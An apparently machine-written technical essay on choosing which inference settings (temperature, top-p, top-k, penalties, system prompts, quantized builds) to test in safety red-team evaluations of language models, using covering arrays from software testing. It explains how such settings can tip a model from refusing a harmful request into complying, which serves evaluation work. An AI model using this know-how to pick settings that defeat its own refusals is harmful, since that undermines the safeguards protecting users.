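# Choosing which inference settings to test in safety evaluations of language models

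## Inference settings and the combinations they allow

A language model is a program that answers a prompt by continuing the text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Training fixes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. Running the trained model is called inference, and whoever runs it chooses the inference settings, such as how much randomness to allow, which standing instructions to put before the user's question, and how precisely to store the weights. These settings can change the model's answer to the same question, including whether it refuses a dangerous request or helps with it.

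Safety evaluations try to measure how often a model helps when it should refuse. A red team, a group that attacks a system to find its faults before other people do, sends the model harmful requests. A judge, which may be a person or another model, labels each response as a refusal or as harmful compliance. These labels are used to estimate the failure rate, which is the probability that the judge labels a response to a given prompt, under given settings, as harmful compliance. Red teams usually estimate this rate at one combination of settings, while the people who deploy the model may use thousands of others. Software engineers have long had the same problem with programs that have too many combinations of options to test, and they have developed ways to choose a small number of them to try.

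A setting is one thing the tester can vary, such as temperature, and a level is one value of it, such as 0.7. A configuration assigns one level to each setting. The configuration space is the set of all valid configurations of the chosen settings and levels.

### How a model produces one token

Two pieces of text normally enter the model. The user prompt is the request. The system prompt is text that the operator of an application writes and places before the conversation, for instance to give the model a role or a list of subjects to avoid; users often never see it. The model processes both as a single sequence of tokens, with markers that separate the operator's part from the user's. From this sequence, and from whatever part of the answer already exists, it computes one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary:

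$$z = f_{\theta}(s, u, y_{<i})$$

Here $s$ is the system prompt, $u$ the user prompt, $y_{<i}$ the answer before position $i$, and $\theta$ the weights. The output $z$ is a list of scores $z_v$, one for each token $v$.

The weights have a precision. Developers commonly release them as 16-bit numbers, and quantization replaces these with numbers of fewer bits to save memory: 8 billion weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. The simplest method divides each weight $w$ by a step size $\Delta$, rounds to the nearest integer that $b$ bits can hold, and multiplies back:

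$$\hat{w} = \Delta \cdot \mathrm{clip}\big(\mathrm{round}(w/\Delta),\; -2^{b-1},\; 2^{b-1}-1\big)$$

At 4 bits, the integer has only 16 possible values. Quantization methods differ in how they choose $\Delta$, how many weights share it, and which weights they leave at higher precision. Two 4-bit copies of the same model can therefore contain different numbers and give different scores. A weight build is one specific copy of a model's weights, identified by its quantization method, bit width and conversion software.

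Next come the penalties, which discourage repetition. The repetition penalty $\rho$ lowers the score of every token that has already occurred:

$$z'_v = \begin{cases} z_v/\rho & \text{if } z_v > 0 \\ \rho\, z_v & \text{if } z_v \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Tokens that have not occurred keep their scores, and $\rho = 1$ switches the penalty off. Some services offer a frequency penalty $\alpha$ and a presence penalty $\beta$ instead. These subtract from the score, with $c_v$ counting how often token $v$ has occurred in the answer so far:

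$$z'_v = z_v - \alpha\, c_v - \beta\,[c_v > 0]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the token has occurred and 0 otherwise.

Temperature $T$ then divides the scores, and a formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{\exp(z'_v/T)}{\sum_w \exp(z'_w/T)}$$

A low temperature $T$ widens the gaps between scores and concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens. As $T$ approaches 0, the probability of the single highest-scoring token approaches 1. Scores can't be divided by zero, so software that accepts temperature 0 takes the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

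Top-k and top-p shorten the list of candidates. Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p ranks the tokens by probability, $p_{(1)} \ge p_{(2)} \ge \dots$, and keeps the first $m$ of them, where

$$m = \min\Big\{\, j : \sum_{r=1}^{j} p_{(r)} \ge P \Big\}$$

and $P$ is the top-p value. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* gives a small case: with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for tokens A, B and C, and a top-p of 0.5, only A and B remain. The software rescales the probabilities of the surviving set $S$ so that they add up to 1,

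$$q_v = \frac{p_v}{\sum_{w \in S} p_w} \quad \text{for } v \in S,$$

and draws one token at random from $q$. It appends that token to the answer and starts again from the first formula, until the model produces a token that ends the response or the answer reaches a length limit.

To see how the steps affect each other, suppose the answer to a harmful request could begin only with the tokens "Sorry" (score 2.4), "Sure" (2.1), "Well" (1.0) or "Here" (0).

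| Temperature | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "Well" | "Here" | "Sure" once top-p is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 72.6% | 26.7% | 0.7% | 0.02% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 55.0% | 35.8% | 7.4% | 1.8% | 39.4% |
| 1.0 | 48.1% | 35.6% | 11.9% | 4.4% | 42.6% |

The same top-p threshold of 0.7 can make "Sure" more or less likely, depending on temperature. At temperature 0.3, "Sorry" alone exceeds the threshold, so top-p removes "Sure". At temperatures 0.7 and 1.0, top-p keeps both tokens and removes the two less likely ones, which makes "Sure" more likely than it was before.

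The same settings can produce different distributions on two servers if the servers apply the steps in different orders. Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used open-source library for running models, divides by temperature before it cuts the list, as in the formulas above. A 2025 version of Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes applying top-k first, then top-p, and then temperature at the final draw. If the cuts come first, "Sorry" and "Sure" both remain under a top-p of 0.7 at every temperature above 0. At temperature 0.3, "Sure" then has a 26.9% chance, compared with none when temperature is applied first.

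### Changing the scores, or acting on finished ones

The system prompt and the weight build enter the first formula, so they change $z$ itself. Penalties, temperature, top-k and top-p operate on $z$ after the model has computed it, which limits their effect at any single step.

Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens, and top-k and top-p only remove tokens from the bottom of it. A penalty can change the order, but only by lowering the scores of tokens that have already occurred, or raising them if it is set to reward repetition. A different system prompt or weight build can raise or lower any token's score, and the only way to find out by how much is to run the model.

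The difference also affects how much computation testing takes. A tester who can read the scores needs only one pass through the model to calculate the first-token probabilities for every combination of penalty, temperature, top-k and top-p. Each additional system prompt requires another pass, and each additional build requires loading another copy of the model. This shortcut works only for the first token, because different draws lead to different partial answers, each with its own scores. To find the failure rate of whole responses, the tester has to generate them.

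### Current practice is one configuration

Recent safety benchmarks keep inference settings fixed. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, Maddula (2026) tested whether emojis, altered spellings and encoded text change how models respond to harmful requests. The study sent 2,100 prompts to each of five models and collected one response per prompt, 10,500 in total, at each model's default decoding settings. Each developer picks its own defaults, so a comparison between two models is partly a comparison between their default settings. Maddula did exclude a sixth model, GPT-OSS 20B, from the main analysis because part of its run had used a different generation configuration.

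Collecting one response per prompt also makes it hard to tell why an individual response changed. The five models together gave 343 harmful responses to the 300 plain-text prompts. In 65 of those cases, the same model responded safely to the same request once Maddula added emojis. The emojis may have caused some of these changes. Where a model's default temperature is above 0, others may have resulted only from random sampling, and one response to each version of the prompt is not enough to distinguish the two causes. The averages over hundreds of prompts are more reliable, and they answer Maddula's question about surface forms at the models' default settings.

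*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, made a similar choice. It ran 46 tests on 121 models, more than 5,000 test runs in all, under what the paper describes as identical inference conditions. Uniform conditions are a reasonable way to compare models, because otherwise a difference in scores might come from the settings, but the study establishes its ranking only for those conditions. Deniz and colleagues also tested how much the ranking depended on the importance given to each kind of test. Using six profiles of user priorities and 10,000 random weightings, they found that the order of closely ranked models shifted with the weights. A comparable check on inference settings would have required running the models again for each new configuration, whereas reweighting existing scores takes almost no computation.

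Security guidance already recommends varying the settings. In September 2025, MITRE, the American nonprofit that maintains a public catalog of software weaknesses, added an entry for generative models whose inference settings produce too many erroneous or unexpected outputs. The entry, *CWE-1434*, advises testers to detect this weakness by changing the settings and comparing the results. It rates this method as only moderately effective because comprehensive tests are hard to design. In its example, a coding assistant at temperature 1.5, well above the default of 1, becomes more likely to recommend software packages that do not exist. An attacker could then publish malicious packages under those names. The entry notes that public vulnerability records contain no clear observed case, so the advice rests on how the mechanism works and on research into invented package names.

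### From settings to a finite space

Temperature can take any value in a range, and a system prompt can be any text. A red team has to reduce each setting to a short list of levels before it can count configurations or choose among them systematically.

For numerical settings, the list should contain the default, the values used in real deployments, and "off" where the software allows it. Extremes the software permits are worth adding if somebody might plausibly use them. Zine, Quinton and Rouvoy (2026) chose values this way in *Pimp My LLM*, which models the options of Hugging Face Transformers to study energy use and accuracy. They took the values from earlier research and the library's documentation. They also fixed settings irrelevant to their question, such as maximum length and stop strings, and still had about 9.37 × 10¹² valid configurations.

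It is tempting to test only the lowest and highest temperature and assume that everything between them falls between the two results. The softmax gives no such assurance. Differentiating it shows how a token's probability responds to temperature:

$$\frac{d \ln p_v}{dT} = \frac{\bar{z} - z'_v}{T^2}$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the average score, weighted by the current probabilities. A token gains probability as temperature rises while its score is below that average, and loses probability once its score is above it. The average itself falls as temperature rises, so a token close to the top can gain at first and lose later. "Sure" does exactly this in the table: it reaches 35.8% at temperature 0.7 and is back to 35.6% at 1.0. The dip is tiny in this example, but nothing in the formula keeps it tiny, and a response involves hundreds of such steps. Intermediate levels earn their place, and a failure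 confined to a narrow band between two levels will still escape.

System prompts need different treatment because they have no order and no limits. A red team can only pick representatives: no system prompt, a one-line generic prompt, a prompt that assigns a role, and a prompt with explicit safety rules. Each level of this setting is then one exact text. A result for one role-playing prompt is evidence about that prompt, and no method of combining settings can show how far it extends to other role-playing prompts. If the evaluation concerns a particular product, the product's real system prompt belongs on the list.

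Model builds come in 16, 8 or 4 bits, but two 4-bit builds can differ in ways that bit width does not capture. It is therefore safer to treat each quantized build as a separate category than as a point on a numerical scale, and to record its quantization method and conversion software along with its bit width. Later evidence on refusal supports treating both builds and system prompts as categories.

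The last ingredient is constraints, the rules that exclude impossible combinations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, accepted a value for temperature or top-p but returned an error if a request set both. Four temperatures and three levels of top-p, one of them "off", make 12 pairs, but only six were possible: each temperature with top-p off, and each of the two remaining top-p levels with temperature left at its default. Documentation does not always state such rules in one place. Zine and colleagues assembled theirs from official documentation, the library's source code and trying configurations out.

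The running example will be the following space, which shows the difficulties but is small enough to count by hand.

| Setting | Levels | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0, 0.3, 0.7, 1.0 | 4 |
| Top-p | 0.7, 0.9, off | 3 |
| Top-k | 20, 50, off | 3 |
| Repetition penalty | 1.0 (off), 1.1, 1.2 | 3 |
| System prompt | none, generic, role, safety rules | 4 |
| Weight build | 16-bit, 8-bit, 4-bit by one method, 4-bit by another | 4 |

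Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 1,728 combinations. With 100 harmful prompts and ten responses to each, a complete test would require 1,728,000 responses, and a person or a program would have to judge each one.

### Masking

Some of the 1,728 combinations are equivalent. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token. Top-k and top-p remove the least probable tokens first, so they never remove that one, and changing top-p from 0.7 to 0.9 has no effect. This is called masking. One setting stops another from having any effect, so a test includes a combination without exercising it.

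At temperature 0, only the penalty, the system prompt and the build still affect the output, which leaves 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 distinct configurations. At the other three temperatures, all the settings can affect it, which adds 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 1,296, for a total of 1,344. The other 384 combinations, 22% of the original list, each duplicate one of the 48.

Duplicates waste money, but false credit is the worse problem. Suppose a test plan contains top-p 0.7 together with top-k 20 in just one configuration, and that configuration has temperature 0. A checklist of pairs would show the pair as tested, although neither setting could have influenced a single token. The remedy is to write masking into the space as a constraint:

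$$T = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{top-p} = \text{off} \;\text{ and }\; \text{top-k} = \text{off}$$

With this rule, every valid configuration is distinct, and the pair has to appear at some temperature where it has an effect. A top-k of 1 would cause the same problem in reverse. As Google Cloud points out, it amounts to greedy decoding, so temperature and top-p have no effect. The running example therefore leaves 1 out of the top-k levels.

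Penalties still matter under greedy decoding because they change the scores before the top token is chosen. In the earlier example with four scores, suppose that the token "Sorry" has already occurred, perhaps because the system prompt contains a stock refusal. (In Hugging Face Transformers, the repetition penalty counts tokens in the prompt as well as in the answer.) With a penalty of 1.1, the score of "Sorry" falls from 2.4 to 2.18, still ahead of the 2.1 for "Sure". With a penalty of 1.2, it falls to 2.0, and greedy decoding opens the answer with "Sure" instead. The scores are invented, but the example shows why a test plan that treats temperature 0 as a single configuration would miss the effect of penalties.

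Some masking depends on the prompt, so no constraint can list it in advance. In the earlier table, a top-p of 0.7 at temperature 0.3 left only "Sorry", which made the choice of that token effectively greedy. When a model gives one token 99% of the probability, a top-p of 0.9 removes all the others and a top-k of 50 has no further effect. At the next step, the probability may be spread over many tokens. If the software reports how many candidates remain at each step, a tester can log that number to see how often a setting had any effect.

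### What hosted models still let callers change

The server can also accept a setting and ignore it. OpenRouter passes requests on to models from many developers, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that if a caller sends temperature, top-p or top-k to Claude Sonnet 5, the request succeeds but the values have no effect. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the service for that model also ignores custom values for those three settings, although a custom frequency or presence penalty produces an error. If a red team swept the running example's temperatures, top-p levels and top-k levels on such a service, it would collect dozens of batches of responses from the same distribution. The batches would differ only by chance, and the team might well report that the model's safety is robust to sampling settings.

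These cases are part of a wider change. Callers of leading hosted models could once set temperature and top-p largely as they chose, but during 2026 the three largest American developers removed most of that control. Google (2026) deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k in its Gemini service on July 21, and in its guide to the models released that day, it instructs developers to remove them. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, accepts no custom temperature or top-p, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). For Claude Haiku 5.5, released on October 7, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that temperature, top-p and top-k can each cause an error. On Amazon's cloud service, Claude Fable 5 accepts only a temperature of 1.0, requires top-p to be at least 0.99, and does not allow top-k, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*.

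Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, is an exception that still accepts all three settings, judging by a November note in which Anthropic describes what happens to its text watermark when a caller changes them. Whether OpenAI's smaller models accept temperature and top-p depends on another setting, reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. The release notes for the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon, do not announce a return of the old controls. A red team should check the rules for the exact model and service, since the same model can return an error for a value through one company and silently ignore that value through another.

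The effect on the running example is drastic.

| Kind of access | What the tester can vary | Distinct configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | all six settings | 1,344 |
| Hosted, with all three sampling settings open | temperature, top-p, top-k, system prompt | 112 |
| GPT-6 Luna with reasoning effort "none" | temperature, top-p, system prompt | 40 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | system prompt, five levels of reasoning effort | 20 |

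With twenty configurations, a team can run them all and use the rest of its budget for more prompts, more system prompts and repeated responses. The case for choosing configurations systematically is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download, quantize and run at any temperature. It also applies inside the companies that build hosted models, where staff can presumably still change settings that customers cannot.

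Hidden settings remain even when the caller has fewer settings to choose from. The provider still runs some build of the weights with some decoding rule, and it can change either one without any change in the caller's request. It can also change other parts of the system. Three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in the way they encoded images, and its changelog advised customers whose work involved images to rerun their evaluations.

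## How covering arrays test every small combination of settings

A red team choosing from 1,344 distinct configurations will have to leave most of them out. A covering array is a list of configurations that is short enough to run but still includes every small combination of levels, such as temperature 1.0 with a 4-bit build. Software engineers accept skipping the other configurations because one or two particular conditions are enough to cause most software failures.

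### Every pair at least once

Suppose a team rules out greedy decoding and looks only at the four settings that act on finished scores. Temperature, top-p, top-k and repetition penalty then have three levels each, which makes 3⁴ = 81 combinations. These nine rows contain every pair of levels:

| Row | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 50 | 1.2 |
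| 3 | 0.3 | off | off | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 50 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | off | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.7 | off | 20 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | off | 1.2 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 20 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 1.0 | off | 50 | 1.0 |

The top-k and penalty columns contain all nine combinations of their values. Top-k 20 occurs with penalty 1.0 in row 1, 1.2 in row 6 and 1.1 in row 8. Top-k 50 occurs with penalty 1.2 in row 2, 1.1 in row 4 and 1.0 in row 9. Top-k "off" occurs with penalty 1.1 in row 3, 1.0 in row 5 and 1.2 in row 7. The other five pairs of columns also contain every combination of their values.

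*Combinatorial Design Theory and Applications for Software Testing* (Kampel, 2024) defines a covering array CA(N; t, k, v) as an array with N rows and k columns, where each column has v possible levels. For any t columns, each of the vᵗ possible combinations of levels appears in at least one row. The number t is called the strength. The table above has strength 2 and is a CA(9; 2, 4, 3). If the settings have different numbers of levels, the array is called mixed-level, and any t columns must contain every combination of their own levels. If constraints rule out some combinations, the array only has to cover the valid ones.

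An orthogonal array meets a stricter condition, in which every combination of t levels appears equally often, λ = N/vᵗ times. The nine-row table also meets this condition, with λ = 1. Equal frequency helps when estimating the average effect of each setting, because each level of one setting then occurs equally often with every level of another. But it also limits how many settings an array can include. Kampel notes that v² rows can hold at most v + 1 settings in such a design, so nine rows can hold at most four three-level settings. An orthogonal array for five would need 18 rows, since its length must be a multiple of nine, whereas a covering array needs only 11. For the six settings of the running example, the length of an orthogonal array would have to be divisible by 16, 12 and 9, so it would need at least 144 rows.

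A full factorial design is simply the list of all combinations. It is the covering array whose strength equals the number of settings.

### How many rows it takes

The running example has six settings with 4, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 levels. To count the two-way combinations, multiply the numbers of levels for each of the 15 pairs of settings and add up the products. The 20 triples of settings work the same way:

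$$\sum_{i<j} v_i v_j = 183, \qquad \sum_{i<j<l} v_i v_j v_l = 847$$

Temperature 0 requires top-p and top-k to be off. This rule removes four pairs, each combining temperature 0 with one of the two active top-p levels or one of the two active top-k levels. It also removes 52 triples. Eight of these combine levels of temperature, top-p and top-k, and the other 44 combine temperature 0 and an active top-p or top-k level with a level of the penalty, system prompt or build. That leaves 179 pairs and 795 triples to cover.

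One configuration contains 15 pairs and 20 triples, so covering all 179 pairs takes at least 12 rows. A tighter bound comes from system prompt and weight build, which have four levels each. They form 16 pairs, and each row can contain only one of them, so every two-way array for this space has at least 16 rows. Temperature, system prompt and build form 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 triples, so a three-way array needs at least 64 rows. Including the three-level penalty as well raises the bound to 192 rows for a four-way array. In general, the bound for a t-way array is the largest number of valid combinations that any t settings form. An array that small may not exist.

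Adding more settings costs surprisingly little. Imagine filling in N rows at random, with k settings of v levels. A given t-way combination appears in any one row with probability 1/vᵗ, so the expected number of combinations missing from all N rows is

$$\binom{k}{t} v^t \left(1 - \frac{1}{v^t}\right)^N$$

If this number is below 1, at least one of the possible lists of N rows must miss nothing. Solving for N shows that

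$$N = t\, v^t \ln(kv)$$

rows are always enough. Each new row cuts the expected number of missing combinations by the same fraction, while new settings increase the number of combinations only as a power of k, which is why k ends up inside a logarithm. Strength sits in the exponent, so each step up multiplies the length by roughly the number of levels. NIST, the American standards institute, gives the same proportionality, vᵗ log n for n settings, and recommends keeping the number of levels per setting below about ten.

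*Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker, Lei and Hunter, 2009) gives two examples of how few tests are needed. Twenty settings with ten levels each have 10²⁰ possible combinations, but 180 tests cover every pair of levels. Ten on/off settings have 1,024 combinations, and 13 tests cover every triple. Kampel describes a much larger case at Adobe, a data-collection product with 2,127 input fields of three levels each. The team could construct arrays up to strength five, but running the four-way tests exhausted the machine's memory.

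### Building an array

Finding the shortest possible array is hard in general, so testers normally use a program that finds a reasonably short one. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several of these programs, including ACTS, AETG, PICT and CASA. ACTS comes from NIST. The main algorithm in ACTS, IPOG, builds an array by adding one setting at a time.

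To cover all pairs in the running example, IPOG would start with two four-level settings, say system prompt and build, and write out all 16 of their combinations. It then extends the array sideways by adding a column for temperature and choosing, in each row, the level that covers the most missing pairs. If pairs are still missing when the column is full, IPOG extends the array downwards by putting each missing pair into a row that has suitable empty cells, or by adding a new row. It repeats both steps for each remaining setting. For strength three, it would start from the 64 combinations of the three four-level settings and track triples instead of pairs.

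This kind of construction produced the following array, which covers all 179 valid pairs in 17 rows, one more than the lower bound. "4-bit A" and "4-bit B" stand for the two quantization methods.

| Row | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k | Penalty | System prompt | Build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | off | off | 1.0 | none | 16-bit |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 50 | 1.1 | none | 8-bit |
| 3 | 0.7 | off | 20 | 1.1 | none | 4-bit A |
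| 4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | off | 1.2 | none | 4-bit B |
| 5 | 1.0 | off | 50 | 1.1 | generic | 16-bit |
| 6 | 0 | off | off | 1.2 | generic | 8-bit |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.9 | off | 1.0 | generic | 4-bit A |
| 8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 20 | 1.0 | generic | 4-bit B |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | off | 1.2 | role | 16-bit |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 20 | 1.1 | role | 8-bit |
| 11 | 0 | off | off | 1.2 | role | 4-bit A |
| 12 | 0.3 | off | 50 | 1.0 | role | 4-bit B |
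| 13 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 20 | 1.2 | safety rules | 16-bit |
| 14 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 50 | 1.0 | safety rules | 8-bit |
| 15 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 50 | 1.0 | safety rules | 4-bit A |
| 16 | 0 | off | off | 1.1 | safety rules | 4-bit B |
| 17 | 0.7 | off | 50 | 1.2 | none | 8-bit |

The first 16 rows cover 178 pairs. The only missing pair is top-k 50 with penalty 1.2, which row 17 covers. The other four cells of that row could hold any valid levels. Because IPOG never revises its earlier choices, it may produce a somewhat longer array for the same space. With 100 harmful prompts and ten responses to each, these 17 configurations require 17,000 responses, compared with 1,344,000 for the whole space.

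To handle constraints, the generator first removes impossible pairs from its list of pairs to cover, since otherwise it would keep adding rows for pairs that can never occur. Then, whenever it fills a cell, it checks that the row can still become a valid configuration. For example, once a row has temperature 0, the generator can only set top-p and top-k to "off".

A team can also ask for higher strength among the settings where it expects trouble. Kampel calls the result a variable-strength array, which covers every combination within each group of settings the tester lists. If the team wants all triples of temperature, top-p and top-k, but only pairs elsewhere, the array needs at least 28 rows, because those three settings have 27 valid combinations above temperature 0 and one at 0. Covering the triples of all six settings would take at least 64 rows.

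Some configurations should always be tested, such as the developer's defaults or the configuration of a deployed product. The team can enter them as fixed rows before generating the array. The generator marks the pairs of settings in those rows as covered and then adds rows for the remaining pairs, so the array ends up with fewer rows than if the team had appended the fixed ones afterwards. Testers at Adobe used the simpler method of appending rows to the finished arrays. They added one row with every field at its minimum and one with every field at its maximum.

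### Pairs that are listed but not tested

The nine-row table shows how much masking can reduce coverage. Suppose the team replaces temperature 0.3 with 0 and forgets the constraint. All 54 pairs still appear in the table, but top-p and top-k now have no effect in rows 1 to 3.

Every pair in this table occurs exactly once, so a pair that has no effect in its row is not tested in any other. Top-p 0.7 with top-k 20 occurs only in row 1, and top-p 0.9 with top-k 50 only in row 2. Four pairs that combine an active top-p or top-k level with a penalty also occur only in these two rows. All six pairs could have been tested at a higher temperature. Another four, such as temperature 0 with top-p 0.7, could not have had an effect in any row. The table therefore includes all 54 pairs, but ten of them are not tested.

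When masking depends on the prompt, the team can recompute coverage after the run from its logs of remaining candidate tokens. It would count top-p 0.9 with top-k 50 as covered only if each setting removed tokens in some responses.

### Measuring the coverage of existing tests

Any list of configurations covers some pairs, even if nobody designed it to. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, by Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, describes how to measure this coverage. For each group of t settings, the tester compares the combinations of levels that occur in the tests with the valid combinations. Total coverage is the share of all valid combinations, across all groups, that occur in the tests. Simple coverage is the share of groups whose valid combinations all occur.

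The two measures can differ widely. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, four tests of four on/off settings contain 19 of the 24 possible pairs of levels, a total coverage of 79%. But only two of the six pairs of settings appear in all four combinations, so simple coverage is 33%. They also measured a suite of more than 7,000 tests for spacecraft software, which engineers had written without trying to cover combinations. It fully covered 82% of the pairs of settings.

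Applied to the running example, total coverage shows how little the usual evaluation plans test:

| Plan | Configurations | Pairs covered (of 179) |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed configuration | 1 | 15 (8%) |
| Temperature sweep, everything else fixed | 4 | 30 (17%) |
| Each setting varied alone from a default | 16 | 90 (50%) |
| The array above | 17 | 179 (100%) |

The third plan starts from a default with temperature 0.7 and both cuts off, and changes one setting at a time. The default contains 15 pairs, and each of the 15 changes adds five more, so the plan covers 90 pairs in 16 rows. The covering array covers every valid pair in 17 rows. However, those rows contain only 328 of the 795 valid triples, or 41%, so the array would probably miss a failure that needs three particular levels.

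Higher coverage does not always find more faults. Kuhn and colleagues cite an experiment with 128 faults planted in five programs, in which varying one setting at a time found as many faults as orthogonal arrays and pairwise arrays did, with fewer tests. Varying one setting at a time can do well when most faults need only one unusual level, or when the faults that need two particular levels happen to include a default. It also makes results easier to interpret, because only the changed setting or chance can explain a difference from the default result.

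### Covering arrays on language models

The first researchers to try covering arrays on language models applied them to the wording of the prompt and did not vary any inference settings. Garn, Kampel, Leithner and colleagues (2023) treated each word of a yes-or-no question as a setting and its synonyms as the levels. Their example, "can you drink alcohol in public in denmark", has four replaceable words with three options each, so a nine-row array can be used instead of all 81 versions of the question. Kampel's dissertation reports the full results. The team generated 90,976 sentences from 9,427 questions and sent them to two models, T5 and the original LLaMA. LLaMA answered 47.45% of the original questions correctly and 45.75% of the generated ones. T5 got below 3% on both because it rarely gave an answer that the software could read as yes or no. Because both models were so weak, the experiment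 could show that the method runs but not whether it finds inconsistencies. Some substitutions also destroyed the meaning, turning a question about the World Cup final into one about an "existence cup final".

*Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, 2025) varied the order of the answers in multiple-choice questions. It used a sequence covering array, which is related to the covering array and includes every possible order of any three answers. For four answers, six reorderings are enough, compared with 23 for an exhaustive test. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its answer at least once on 21% of marketing questions and 98% of algebra questions, the lowest and highest rates among eight subjects. On the four subjects tested both ways, the six reorderings detected 78% to 100% of the questions that the exhaustive test flagged.

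Some of the changes in those figures may be due to chance rather than order, but how many is unknown. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that the model did not always give the same answer to the same ordering, and 23 attempts allow more chance changes than six. As Kampel states, testers who use covering arrays normally assume that identical inputs give identical outputs, so one appearance of each combination is enough. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest that language models may need arrays in which every combination appears several times, but they don't say how many. They also did not vary inference settings.

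In *Imperative Interference*, Mason (2026) divided the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, into 56 blocks, of which 22 could be removed without breaking the tool. Mason removed each block alone to measure its separate contribution, then used a two-way covering array to remove blocks in combination. On Claude Haiku 4.5, removing pairs of blocks lowered the average score for following instructions by 0.116 with the prompt in English, but raised it by 0.010 with the prompt in Spanish. Mason kept temperature at 0, ran three trials per test, and measured obedience to instructions about style and tool use, not refusal of harmful requests.

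*Using Combinatorial Optimization to Design a High quality LLM Solution* (Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues, 2024), from IBM, includes temperature in a plan to find the best way to have a model summarize code. The other settings included maximum length, the choice of model and several variations of the prompt, which made about 200,000 combinations. A pairwise plan reduced these to 12. The paper also mentions greedy decoding as a reason to use constraints.

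But Ackerman and colleagues tested the analysis only on simulated scores. They gave each of 265 configurations a random success rate that did not depend on its settings, and drew 30 scores from each. Their regression still showed a highly significant effect of temperature, probably because it treated the 7,950 scores as independent, although the 30 from each configuration shared the same success rate. A red team that collects many responses from each of a few configurations could make the same mistake. Studies of energy use and accuracy have run two-way samplers on real inference settings, but none of the work described here used a covering array of inference settings to measure harmful compliance.

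Pairwise arrays can also find fewer failures than simpler ways of choosing tests. In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) distorted both the image and the question given to models that answer questions about pictures. They ran all 400 combinations of five image distortions and five text distortions at four strengths each, always with greedy decoding, which let them calculate what any smaller set of tests would have found. Among the questions that two Qwen models answered correctly under each distortion alone but failed under some combination, pairwise arrays of 25 combinations found 53–57%. Starting with the strongest distortions found 65–68% with the same number of tests, and an order learned from other models' failures found about 80%.

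In that experiment, a failure could depend on the type and strength of both distortions, a four-way combination that a pairwise array may not include. Distortions also have an obvious order of severity, so the tester can make a good guess about where to look first. System prompts and weight builds have no such order, so a red team starting on a new model has less to guide it. Once the team has results from similar models, it could add the configurations that failed there to the array as fixed rows.

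## How many conditions a software failure usually needs

A pairwise array is efficient only if most failures need no more than two particular levels. Until 1999, nobody had studied how often failures need more than that. NIST then began counting the conditions behind recorded failures and found a pattern now called the interaction rule. Most software failures need only one or two conditions, progressively fewer need three or more, and no reported failure has needed more than six.

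### Counting conditions in failure reports

The earliest data came from medical devices. In *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, Wallace and Kuhn studied American recalls caused by software between 1983 and 1997. They identified the type of fault in 342 recalls, but only 109 descriptions were detailed enough to show what had triggered the failure. One device gave no warning when users set its carbon dioxide alarm above the upper limit, a failure that needed only one condition. A ventilator could fail when two conditions were met, an altitude adjustment of 0 meters and a flow below 2.2 liters per minute. Only three of the 109 failures needed more than two conditions. The most complicated needed four: a patient had received a demand dose, 31 days had passed, nobody had changed the pump's clock, and the battery was charged.

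Kuhn and Reilly (2002), in *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*, studied bug reports from two open-source programs, the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. They read all 194 Mozilla reports marked as critical, verified and fixed, and 171 Apache reports. From each description, they worked out how many conditions would reproduce the bug. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, did the same for 329 error reports from a large NASA system that stores scientific data and was still in development and integration testing.

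*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) compares these results with failures in network security products, faults that researchers planted in aircraft collision-avoidance software, and 3,045 publicly reported vulnerabilities that let an attacker put a system out of service. NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* attributes the network security data to a 2006 dissertation by K. Z. Bell. The table shows the percentage of failures that need at most the given number of conditions.

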